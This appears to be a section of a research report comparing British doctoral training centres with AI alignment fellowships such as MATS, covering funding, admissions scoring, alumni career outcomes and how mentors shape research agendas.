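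Findings from social science centres may not apply to EPSRC's centres. Social science centres covered many disciplines, and some linked as many as ten universities, so two students in the same yearly group might never meet. Laboratory subjects bring students together because they use the same equipment. McGee (2023), in *Support, belonging and access*, surveyed 209 students and interviewed 11 staff in centres and partnerships across the research councils. She found benefits in friendship, peer support and contact with companies, but also complaints about competition and belonging. McGee had managed students in a centre and discusses how this might have affected her research.

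These reviews cover satisfaction, skills and, to a lesser extent, jobs. No reviewer sorted theses or later papers by topic to find out whether centre students worked on different questions from other students or stayed in their subject afterwards. No British review provides a test comparable to those in the United States, where IGERT's evaluators asked graduates how many disciplines their dissertations had drawn on, and the Snowbird experiment suggested that later career incentives might undo such training.

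As with IGERT, evaluators could compare the winning teams with those that lost at the last stage. EPSRC has published the investigators' names and a summary for each bid that reached that stage, so they could check whether the winners' later research moved further towards the subject of their bid than the losers' did.

### Cost, concentration and steering

In its plan for 2011 to 2015, EPSRC announced that it would stop funding project studentships, the doctoral places that supervisors wrote into research grants, to protect the centres and its block grants. These places were the British version of research assistantships, and losing them took a choice away from individual professors. In May 2012 about 100 scientists carried a coffin to the prime minister's door to protest against the "death of British science".

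Their leader, the chemist Tony Barrett of Imperial College London, said that professors could no longer recruit students for exploratory research, where new ideas come from. Centres were restricted to official priorities, which he compared to East Germany in the 1970s, and he called the time spent on soft skills a waste of talent. Adrian Sutton, who chaired a centre at Imperial, said that training a student in a centre cost 60% more than an ordinary doctorate, so the money for 160 ordinary students would pay for only 100 in centres. EPSRC funded 1,000 fewer students in 2011–12 than in the year before, though its budget was also shrinking in real terms.

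EPSRC partly conceded in its 2021 review, which recommended stable funding for basic research, such as the block grants, alongside a more flexible fund for national priorities. The review also suggested attaching studentships to research grants again in the most important strategic areas. It argued that doctoral projects give students freedom to try risky ideas because the results are not fixed in advance.

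How far the centres can steer British research depends on how many students they train. The 2019 round had room for about 920 new students a year. EPSRC sponsored about half of the 4,900 students who started doctorates with UKRI money in 2022–23, and it funds roughly a third of all British doctoral students in its subjects. That implies about 7,350 new students a year in those subjects, of whom about one in eight joined an EPSRC centre. The estimate is rough, partly because companies and universities pay for some centre students, but it suggests that Barrett's comparison with East Germany was far-fetched, at least for the system as a whole. In a small subject such as fusion, one centre might train a large share of the new students.

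The concentration of funded places in fewer universities is easier to document. Bristol and University College London each lead seven of the 65 centres from 2024, and Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford lead four each, so five universities lead 40% of them. In the social sciences, 86 universities could take ESRC students in 2010, but only 46 could after the centres opened. Budd and colleagues point out that newer universities, which recruit more students from poorer families, lost the most. ESRC later moved to larger partnerships that include 73 universities. It funds only about 12% of social science doctorates, but staff at excluded universities told interviewers that they had also lost status.

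Students outside the centres, even at the same university, may feel second-class. Sutton thought that the centres were raising standards for everyone because good practice spread. Rodger agreed that it could, but said that spreading it at Warwick had taken a great deal of her own effort. She accepted that interdisciplinary projects would "never have the depth" of ordinary ones, but supported the centres because they created communities. The 2021 review recommended that all EPSRC students have access to placements, conferences and similar activities, whatever their funding route. Placements cost money, so this will be hard to do while UKRI is supporting fewer new students. The number fell from 6,835 in 2018–19 to 5,580 three years later.

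### The AI centres

In 2019 UKRI created separate centres for AI, after a government-commissioned review of the industry. Sixteen centres at 14 universities were to train 1,000 students over five years. UKRI provided £100 million, companies £78 million and the universities £23 million, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019). Forty-eight institutions had bid, and 12 of the 14 that succeeded belonged to the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities, according to the Russell Group's *PhDs to embrace challenges with AI* (2019).

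One of the 16, the centre for Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London, sought to make AI safe through symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason with explicit rules and models. People can read these rules and sometimes prove that a program following them will behave correctly (STAI CDT's *PhD programme*). Most of today's powerful AI systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and are much harder to check. Students take courses in symbolic methods and ethics, do a group project with companies, and share laboratory space and an annual retreat. The centre advertised 12 funded places for 2022 and admitted 20 students in October 2023, its fifth annual cohort.

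STAI CDT's *Theses* lists ten completed between 2023 and 2025. Judging by the titles, the students ranged well beyond symbolic AI.

| Subject | Theses |
|---|---|
| Checking, explaining or taking apart neural networks | 3 |
| How people respond to AI explanations, and the transparency of social media | 2 |
| Learning and deception by AI agents | 2 |
| Finding causes in data | 1 |
| Linking neural networks to symbols | 1 |
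| Moral uncertainty | 1 |

Francis Rhys Ward's thesis on deception is close to the concerns of alignment research. Another student tested how reliably large language models write code. The titles don't show much about methods, and some of these students may have used symbolic techniques to study neural networks, as people who verify networks mathematically often do. Still, over nine years the centre seems to have kept its general aim of safety while many of its students turned from the subject named in its bid to the kind of AI that was advancing fastest.

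The centre's first intake also shows the selection effect. Three of its students joined one research group at Imperial in 2019, and one, Patrick Henriksen, had already been a master's student there, according to SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2019). His thesis was on verifying neural networks. The centre paid for his doctorate, but the group had probably shaped his interests before he enrolled.

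There is little information about graduates' jobs. Richard Willis took a postdoctoral post on a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems (STAI CDT (2025)). He and Madeleine Waller, another graduate with a postdoctoral post, spoke to current students at the 2026 retreat. A centre naturally invites its successful graduates to speak, so these two cases can't show how many graduates stay in safety research.

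King's College London now runs its own doctoral programme, which it describes as building on the centre. The programme has added law and the digital humanities, and its projects include studies of AI's effects on work. If the university keeps funding it, research on the subject will continue beyond the original grant, in a broader form.

UKRI launched a second competition for AI centres in 2022, offering up to £117 million for 10 to 15 of them. It invited 32 teams to submit full proposals (UKRI (2023)) and announced the winners just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Partners added £110 million. The University of York won a centre that deals only with AI safety, which it calls the country's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme of its kind. Its students prepare for work in fields such as transport, healthcare and national security, where a faulty system could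 kill people. York's bid was already on UKRI's list in May, before the summit, which may have helped to publicise this interest in safety.

### Funding policy in 2025 and 2026

Some of the focal awards that are replacing the centres have narrower subjects and closer links to government policy. Eight awards in engineering biology and in AI for the biosciences will support more than 150 students from 2026, with over £17 million in funding (UKRI). That is about 19 students each, far fewer than the 50 or so in an EPSRC centre. Another call, made jointly with the housing ministry, offered up to £5.9 million for doctoral training in fire engineering (EPSRC's *Focal award*). In these cases the government chose the subject, and universities competed only to teach it.

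The government has also started to pay some students more than others. Its TechExpert pilot adds £10,000 a year to the stipends of British students, and others who pay home fees, at selected centres in priority technologies, according to GovDiff's *TechExpert* (2026). At York this raises the stipend by nearly half, to £31,000. Until now the councils have steered students mainly by deciding how many places each subject had. Higher pay could draw people from other subjects, or it could go to people who would have studied AI anyway. Because only some centres and students qualify, an evaluator could test this by comparing how applications changed among those that qualify and those that don't.

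In August 2026 UKRI opened a £25 million competition for "venture doctorates", whose students will start a business as well as do research. Each award must support at least 50 students, according to C2D3's *Coming soon*. Most of the 65 centres from 2024 will admit their last group in 2028 (UKRI's *Doctoral focal award investments*), and EPSRC will have to decide before then which of their subjects to keep funding.

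## Alignment fellowships: whom they admit and where their alumni go

Students in the British AI centres spend four years on a doctorate, and public money covers much of the cost. Most alignment fellowships last three to five months, lead to no degree and depend on charities or AI companies for funding. Several report that 75% to 80% or more of their alumni still work in the field. It is unclear how much of this the training caused, because the programmes mostly admit people who already want to work on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research.

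### The short programmes

By the summer of 2026, MATS had 631 alumni. Its summer round was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In September it added a 10-week autumn round to its 12-week winter and summer rounds. Three rounds the size of the summer one would train 360 people a year.

MATS mentors come from AI companies, non-profit research groups and the UK AI Security Institute. They meet each fellow for at least an hour a week, and MATS research managers help fellows plan their work and get past obstacles. MATS accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension.

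Cash donations to MATS rose from about $6.2 million in 2024 to $20.9 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors. AI companies have given only computing credits. The stipend rose from $15,000 for summer 2026 to $19,200 for summer 2027, with free housing and food.

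Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, runs its own fellowship. The company planned it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, but more than 200 have taken part since early 2025, and placements now last four months. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 in all. Some newer fellows will work on subjects other than alignment. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists five areas, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, which developers also use to make models more capable.

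Astra, a five-month fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Some of its mentors take part through fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly with Constellation. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot running from September 2026 to February 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker said OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams.

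ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a course in London, where about 30 people spend four or five weeks working through programming exercises in pairs and then do a short project. It pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Some participants go on to MATS or to LASR Labs, which runs 13-week research placements in the same building and pays £11,000.

### Money for doctorates

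Funders have also supported alignment research by funding PhD students. Open Philanthropy started its AI Fellowship in 2018. Each year it selected a small class of doctoral students in machine learning and paid each student's tuition and a stipend for up to five years. It appears to have made its last awards in 2022.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has offered PhD fellowships in AI existential safety, meaning research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Fellows receive five years of tuition, $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund, according to the institute's *PhD Fellows*. The institute has a similar scheme for students of US–China AI governance, but it is not accepting applications for that scheme in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme,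 and has set no date for reopening, according to its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*.

The Cooperative AI Foundation still offered doctoral funding in 2026. Its fellowship supports research on how AI systems cooperate with one another and with people, and covers living expenses but not tuition (*PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI*, 2026).

| Programme | Length | Pay | Intake | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
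| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 more months | $6,400 a month from January 2027, plus housing and meals | About 120 in summer 2026; three rounds a year | Mainly Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | More than 200 since early 2025 | Anthropic |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Two rounds started in 2026 | Constellation |
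| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Monthly stipend | Pilot round | OpenAI |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | Expenses only | 27 in May 2026 | Open Philanthropy, for a 2024 round |
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Up to 5 years of a PhD | Tuition and a stipend | Small yearly classes | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowships | 5 years of a PhD | Tuition and $40,000 a year | None in autumn 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
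| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Up to 3 years of a PhD | Up to $40,000 a year | Current and future PhD students | Cooperative AI Foundation |

Short programmes have therefore been expanding while two of the main sources of private doctoral money have stopped or paused.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS publishes an outline of its admissions process but not its scoring rules. Those rules and most of the numbers here come from 31 linked analyses dated 10 May 2026, with an overview in MATS (2026). The analyses are unsigned and are not on MATS's website. The analyst had application records, mentors' ratings and alumni survey data, and made recommendations for the next round, so probably worked for MATS.

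MATS's pages confirm the size of the round and the order of the stages. The 126 offers went to 5.7% of applicants, within the 4% to 7% that MATS gives as its usual rate. But the weights and the multiplier don't appear on its public pages, so those figures come only from the analyses.

The table uses the counts in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The table's last column covers applicants to the empirical track, which involves running experiments on AI models. Applicants could choose several tracks.

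| Stage | All applicants | Chose the empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 |

The analyses say that about 600 people reached the final stage, which seems to refer to the empirical track alone.

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose their tracks. A large language model removed the 212 who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria, which eliminated 1,187 applicants, more than any other step. Applicants with lower scores could also reach the final stage by three other routes, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*.

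In the final stage, applicants chose streams, and mentors assessed 519 of them through interviews or test tasks. The mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

### The score and its multiplier

For the empirical track, the second-stage score was

score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S,

where R is research skill, T is technical execution and S is soft skills. Technical execution was itself an average, made up of 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The multiplier m was 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, for direct, adjacent or distant experience.

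Suppose three applicants each earn 8 out of 10 on everything. The applicant with directly relevant experience scores 8.0 overall, the one with adjacent experience 7.4, and the one with distant experience 6.4. An applicant with distant experience who earned full marks on everything would score 8.0, the same as the first applicant.

The policy tracks also gave less weight to less relevant experience. They scored analytical communication instead of technical execution and adjusted research skill scores for both policy and technical relevance, according to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*

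MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tested the formula on 480 final-stage empirical applicants, 65 of whom mentors ranked. The formula scored a randomly chosen ranked applicant above a randomly chosen unranked one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weights fitted to the mentors' choices raised this to 71%, and equal weights on all five components gave 67% again, so the exact weights made little difference. The fitted weights put 23% on mathematics, compared with 7% in the formula, and nothing on machine learning engineering.

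Changing the multipliers improved the prediction by less than one percentage point, and the analyst concluded that the existing ones were essentially optimal. But the test only measures how well the score predicts whom mentors will rank. If mentors prefer people who have already worked on something close to their own subject, a score that marks everyone else down will predict their rankings well, even if applicants from distant subjects would do good research once admitted. The analyst had no ratings of the fellows' performance because the round had not started.

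### Did selection find the best researchers?

Mentors' ratings of fellows in earlier rounds were hard to predict from applications. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8% of the variation in one round, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. The analyst summarises this as less than 25%, which is true only of the first of those rounds. The ratings are also crude, because mentors tended to give a fellow similar marks on all four qualities they rated, which included research execution and knowledge of AI safety.

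Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission well but were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings in all three rounds. The analyst advised MATS to drop the test or give it less weight. That may go too far, because mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom had scored well. The test could still help separate strong applicants from weak ones, even if it doesn't distinguish well among the strong. For its winter 2027 round, MATS gives all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and empirical applicants who advance far enough also take a coding assessment of three to five hours.

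Admissions favoured people who already had links to the field. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. MATS tells applicants that it wants people who are committed to alignment, security or governance rather than to AI careers in general, and who already know the main arguments about AI risk. It also says it welcomes people without machine learning experience who can show strong reasoning, though the preference for applicants with existing links works against many of them.

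### Where alumni work

In 2024 MATS surveyed the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% working on alignment, though some of the independent researchers may have been between jobs.

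The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 85 or so people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS found a small sign of this. One person in the original data was working on making AI more capable, and two more alumni in such jobs replied only after the count had closed.

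A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, and MATS warns that respondents tended to be engaged and successful. The survey's job figures are unreliable. Among 18 respondents from the most recent round, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. The two categories can overlap, but it is hard to believe that all 18 had joined a frontier lab, so the answers were probably misclassified.

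For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 participants in nine programmes on LinkedIn rather than relying on survey replies. The programmes included MATS, the GovAI fellowship in AI governance, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. About 80% of the participants were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, judged by eye whether each job counted, and describes the result as a rough indication. The sample includes people who were still on a fellowship, who count as working in the field by definition. It omits anyone who did not list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have changed careers may be less likely to list it.

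In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the sample, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This share matters for judging the programmes because a fellowship can teach skills that people then use to make AI more powerful. Clay did not publish a breakdown by company or role.

MATS has newer figures, but doesn't explain how it collected them.

| Group | How the figure was obtained | Share in AI safety |
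|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni up to summer 2023 | Survey with 72 replies | 78% |
| Fellows of nine programmes | LinkedIn profiles, judged by Clay | About 80% |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | MATS's count | 80% |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2026 | MATS's count | 75% |
| Astra's first round | Constellation's count | Over 80% |

MATS gave the 80% figure in its summer 2026 announcement, for people who had finished before 2025. It now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. Either the 2025 alumni were less likely to be in the field, some earlier alumni had left it, or MATS now counts differently. MATS also says that about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

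Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past rounds later joined the company to work full-time on safety and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. An earlier notice put the share who produced papers at over 80%, but the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* attributes that figure to one early round. Many of the most recent fellows have also had little time to publish.

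### What alumni credit

The 2025 survey asked MATS alumni how the programme had helped them. They named research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional contacts 24 times, a reference from their mentor 21 times and individual support from MATS staff 13 times. Skill was the most common answer, but alumni named a CV, contacts or a reference 75 times in total, and these can help someone get hired without making them a better researcher.

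The 2024 survey had similar results. Among alumni, 49% said MATS had increased their skills in ways that helped them get through job applications, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. Of the respondents, 82% called their fellow participants the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. One described learning about the field as "an osmosis process".

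When MATS asked alumni about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, though, and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Only 8% thought MATS had made their work much better. Some reported drawbacks, such as less time to improve at programming, a strained relationship with a PhD supervisor, or a feeling of not belonging in the field.

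The strongest claims concern new organisations. According to MATS, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, said the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". This is better evidence than a general feeling of having benefited, because a founder can usually say where the founders met and where the idea came from. But MATS chose to publish the quotation, and founders who would have started their organisations anyway are less likely to appear in its advertisements.

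### Selection and training in the alumni figures

None of these numbers measures the effect of training, because none has a comparison group. MATS selects for commitment to the field and relevant experience, so many of its alumni would probably have worked on AI safety anyway.

Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's May 2026 course, six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end, but ARENA notes that all six had those offers before the course started. Another six were being considered for jobs, and only two of those applications came directly from the course. Eight participants had arrived from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

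The same people also appear in several programmes' results. In the LinkedIn study, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship. Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% at MATS. If someone does ERA, then MATS, and then takes a job at Anthropic, both programmes can count the job as a success. Companies that run fellowships have a further advantage because they can hire their own fellows. Anthropic sees each fellow work for four months before deciding, so its 35% partly reflects how many people it wanted to hire.

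There is better evidence that a short course teaches skills. On a ten-point scale, ARENA participants' average confidence in building a particular kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 before the course to 7.9 after it. They rated themselves, and there was no comparison group, but few people would learn this by chance in five weeks. Participants estimated that learning the whole course alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, about a month longer. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

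MATS could run a near-miss comparison between the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list. If 75% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety five years later, the margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about 14 points either way, so one round could barely detect even a large effect. Pooling several rounds would reduce the margin of error.

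Rejected applicants can also reapply and be admitted later. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants in summer 2026, about a quarter, had applied before. Others on the waiting list will have gone to Anthropic, Astra or LASR Labs. The comparison would then measure MATS against another fellowship, as happens with the NSF's near misses.

### A few months or a doctorate

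MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on research, or up to about 15 months with an extension. A doctorate takes about four years at a British doctoral centre and often five or six in the United States. Fellows work among people from AI companies and safety organisations, while doctoral students usually work in university departments where few others may study alignment.

Fellowships also pay better and offer more computing power. A four-month Anthropic fellowship pays more than the Future of Life Institute's $40,000 stipend does in a year and a half. The institute provides $10,000 for research expenses, while from January 2027 a MATS fellow on a technical track can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing alone.

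The main argument for the short route is speed. Constellation presents Astra as a response to AI advancing "at unprecedented speed", and someone who starts a five-year doctorate now will probably finish in a very different field. A short placement also lets people find out quickly whether the work suits them. One MATS alumnus went into technical research because of the programme and was still not sure that this was a good thing. Trying out research through a doctorate would have taken that person much longer. Fellowships are also open to people without the usual qualifications. Among respondents to the 2024 survey, 40% had no degree higher than a bachelor's, and Anthropic does not ask for a PhD or previous papers.

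Doctorates offer more time and security. Independent researchers rely on one short grant after another. One former fellow described the work as "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. Five years of guaranteed funding would remove that insecurity and let a student attempt a project that might fail. A mentor who needs results by the end of a 12-week project has good reason to avoid that risk.

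MATS accepts part of this argument. In August 2026 it launched the MATS Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months, because important problems often require "years of sustained, concentrated effort". The Residency will take up to 30 people a year, and one track offers a two-year research post instead of a PhD or postdoctoral position. But it is meant for experienced researchers, so beginners who want several years of training will still need a doctorate. MATS recommends a master's or PhD with a strong supervisor as one way to prepare for its fellowship.

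The alignment fellowships last three months, which may also be too short to change a researcher permanently. The NIH associates stayed for two or three years, and nobody has shown a lasting effect from a three-month placement.

Many people combine a fellowship with a PhD. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA in June 2026, 12 held or were working towards PhDs, often in subjects such as neuroscience and particle physics, and many of the 12 wanted to leave academia. Some LASR Labs alumni do safety research in their doctoral programmes. One MATS alumnus returned to Imperial College London to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project, and another paused a PhD to join Anthropic.

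Fellows who join companies seldom supervise doctoral students, but they can become fellowship mentors within a few years. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that he has mentored 50 junior researchers in three years at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Seven of them now do similar work at frontier labs. One, Arthur Conmy, leads a team under Nanda and had his own MATS stream in summer 2026, for which he planned to interview some of the applicants Nanda could not take.

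## Who chooses the questions alignment fellows work on

Most alignment fellows work on a question that someone else has largely set. A grant-maker chooses which programmes to support, a programme chooses its mentors, and the mentors decide which projects to offer and which applicants to take. Arthur Conmy, whom Nanda mentored in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), now offers fellows projects in the same subject.

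### From the grant-maker to the project

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the main funder of MATS, employed its own researchers to work out how much AI safety mattered. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that an early summary of the hypotheses his team investigated was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Investigating these hypotheses could help a funder decide how much to spend on alignment, but not which kind of alignment research to support.

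Funders influence the kind of research fellows do through their opinions of individual mentors. MATS wrote in its review of the winter 2023–24 round that the number of fellows it could take depended on its funding, which depended partly on "funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". A programme that invites mentors its funders doubt can therefore expect money for fewer fellows. MATS would also struggle to find another funder with different tastes, because nearly all its money comes from two closely linked sources.

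MATS's executive picks the mentors from people who express interest. It considers how far an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it could start a new approach if one proves necessary. It also considers how experienced the mentor is, what the mentor would otherwise be doing, and how the choice would affect the rest of the field. Relying on trusted experts favours agendas that established researchers respect, while looking for new approaches favours unusual ones. MATS doesn't say how much weight each criterion gets, so outsiders can't tell which of these two usually matters more.

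In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford every fellow its mentors wanted, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable. This meant an experienced mentor might get four places before a newcomer got one. The mentors then screened applicants, mostly with their own questions and tasks, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. According to MATS, applicants in 2026 still faced different tests depending on the mentors and streams they chose.

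MATS defends this system by arguing that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. They probably are, but that doesn't mean their projects are the ones the field most needs. Mentors also have good reason to give fellows a piece of their own research. Of the mentors MATS surveyed, 95% said that time spent on another fellow would have been taken away from their own projects, and progress on those projects was among the benefits of mentoring they named most often.

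How much say fellows have after that varies by stream. The table covers five streams from summer 2026, based on the mentors' descriptions on the MATS website.

| Stream | Subject | How a fellow gets a project |
|---|---|---|
| "Megastream", a coalition of mentors | Many kinds of experiment on language models | Dozens of researchers pitch projects; fellows try some for about a week, state preferences and receive an assignment |
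| AI control | Monitoring AI systems and testing the monitors | The mentor proposes several projects; fellows may suggest others |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave | Mentor and fellow decide together, within ARC's research goals |
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations, the theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system | Mentor and fellow settle on a topic by the second week |
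| Arthur Conmy | Testing interpretability methods on safety problems | The mentor talks through project ideas with the fellow |

In all five streams, the mentor sets the subject and fellows choose a question within it. Fellows at GovAI, which studies AI governance, do a project "of their choice", according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). Governance research needs little equipment, so fellows there depend less on their supervisors' tools.

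A project from Anthropic's fellowship shows how closely a question can follow from the mentor's work. Anthropic's interpretability team had invented the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The tool estimates how small changes in the model's internal activity affect what comes later, and averages the estimates over many positions in a text. Some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. This version, from a project led by the fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The question of how to improve the lens could hardly have come from outside the team that built it.

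Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report another fellowship project of this kind. It was on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. Anthropic's researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders for years, and these fellows were in much the same position as research assistants.

### The mix of subjects

In winter 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability. Of the 23 mentors MATS named for that round, at least five worked on the subject: Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Jessica Rumbelow, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Stephen Casper. All five co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Several others, including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, worked on related methods. Interpretability may have had a larger share of fellows than of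 mentors, because experienced mentors such as Nanda took more fellows.

MATS thought its portfolio had too much interpretability and planned to shift away from it, set up an advisory board to help choose mentors, and support more mentors in AI governance. It also worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research "might unintentionally steer the composition" of the field, since it was training about 60 people while the field had about 500 technical researchers.

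By a rough calculation, one round could raise interpretability's share of the field by about four percentage points. Suppose 100 of the 500 researchers, or 20%, already worked on interpretability. If all 63 fellows joined the field and 33 of them took up interpretability, its share would rise to 133 out of 563, or about 24%. The real effect was probably smaller, because not everyone stayed and many fellows were already in the field. When asked what they would have done without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. Still, several rounds with the same mix could change the balance of a field this small.

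In autumn 2026 MATS had seven tracks, including new ones for biosecurity and for founding organisations and building the field (MATS). That summer, 107 of its 126 offers had gone to people who chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. MATS seems to have broadened its range mostly by adding practical subjects.

Comparing this with the mix of the whole field is harder because researchers don't divide neatly into agendas. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts*, part of a catalogue of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people work on one branch of interpretability, which builds monitors that take little compute to detect hidden misalignment in models that are in use. That would be 10% to 20% of a field of 500, though the field has grown since MATS made its count. The catalogue lists Nanda and Jack Lindsey, who have both mentored fellows,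 among the people working on this branch. Because many of the same people train fellows and lead the research, similar proportions in the programme and the field would not show which influenced the other.

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg analyses projects and streams at four programmes. He calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu" because senior researchers choose them based on what they expect to matter. If so, the mix of projects is a better guide to what mentors think is important than to what newcomers want to study.

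### From fellow to mentor in interpretability

Candidates for Nanda's stream start learning his methods before he has finished choosing fellows. In winter 2023–24 they spent a month on a remote course that ended in a short research project, which he used to decide whom to keep. For summer 2026 the course lasted five weeks and took about 32 people, of whom about eight would go on to the 12-week research phase, according to a MATS notice by Vivian Ha (2025). The other 24 or so also received weeks of training in his approach.

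*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows, through its author list, where such training can lead. It sets out questions for the field to work on, so its authors had some claim to speak for the field. The table groups the first 25 authors by the employer they listed.

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Universities | 7 |
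| Other companies and non-profits | 7 |

According to MATS, its alumni co-founded Apollo and Leap Labs, where Rumbelow worked. Another author, Joseph Miller, gave MATS as his employer, and Nanda had mentored Conmy. So nine of the 25 either worked for MATS or an organisation its alumni had started, or had trained under one of its best-known mentors. People from a programme only about three years old were therefore helping to set the agenda for other researchers. MATS didn't necessarily create their interest in the subject, since Sharkey was already a leading researcher in it when he mentored for the programme.

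Alumni also trained others. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, became a MATS mentor. Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, another organisation that alumni founded, was already mentoring in winter 2023–24. Francis Rhys Ward, who wrote his thesis on deception at the British doctoral centre for safe and trusted AI, mentored in the same round. In university departments, a student usually takes a decade or more to become a supervisor.

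Alignment's much shorter cycle could entrench an agenda, but it can also spread a change of mind quickly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure its progress by experiment. Conmy was a co-author. The announcement appeared on 1 December, and applications for Nanda's summer stream closed on 23 December. In the stream's description, Nanda invites fellows to use whatever method suits the problem, including simply reading a model's written reasoning. The fellows who arrived in June were therefore working to priorities the team had announced only six months earlier.

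### Tractable problems and hard ones

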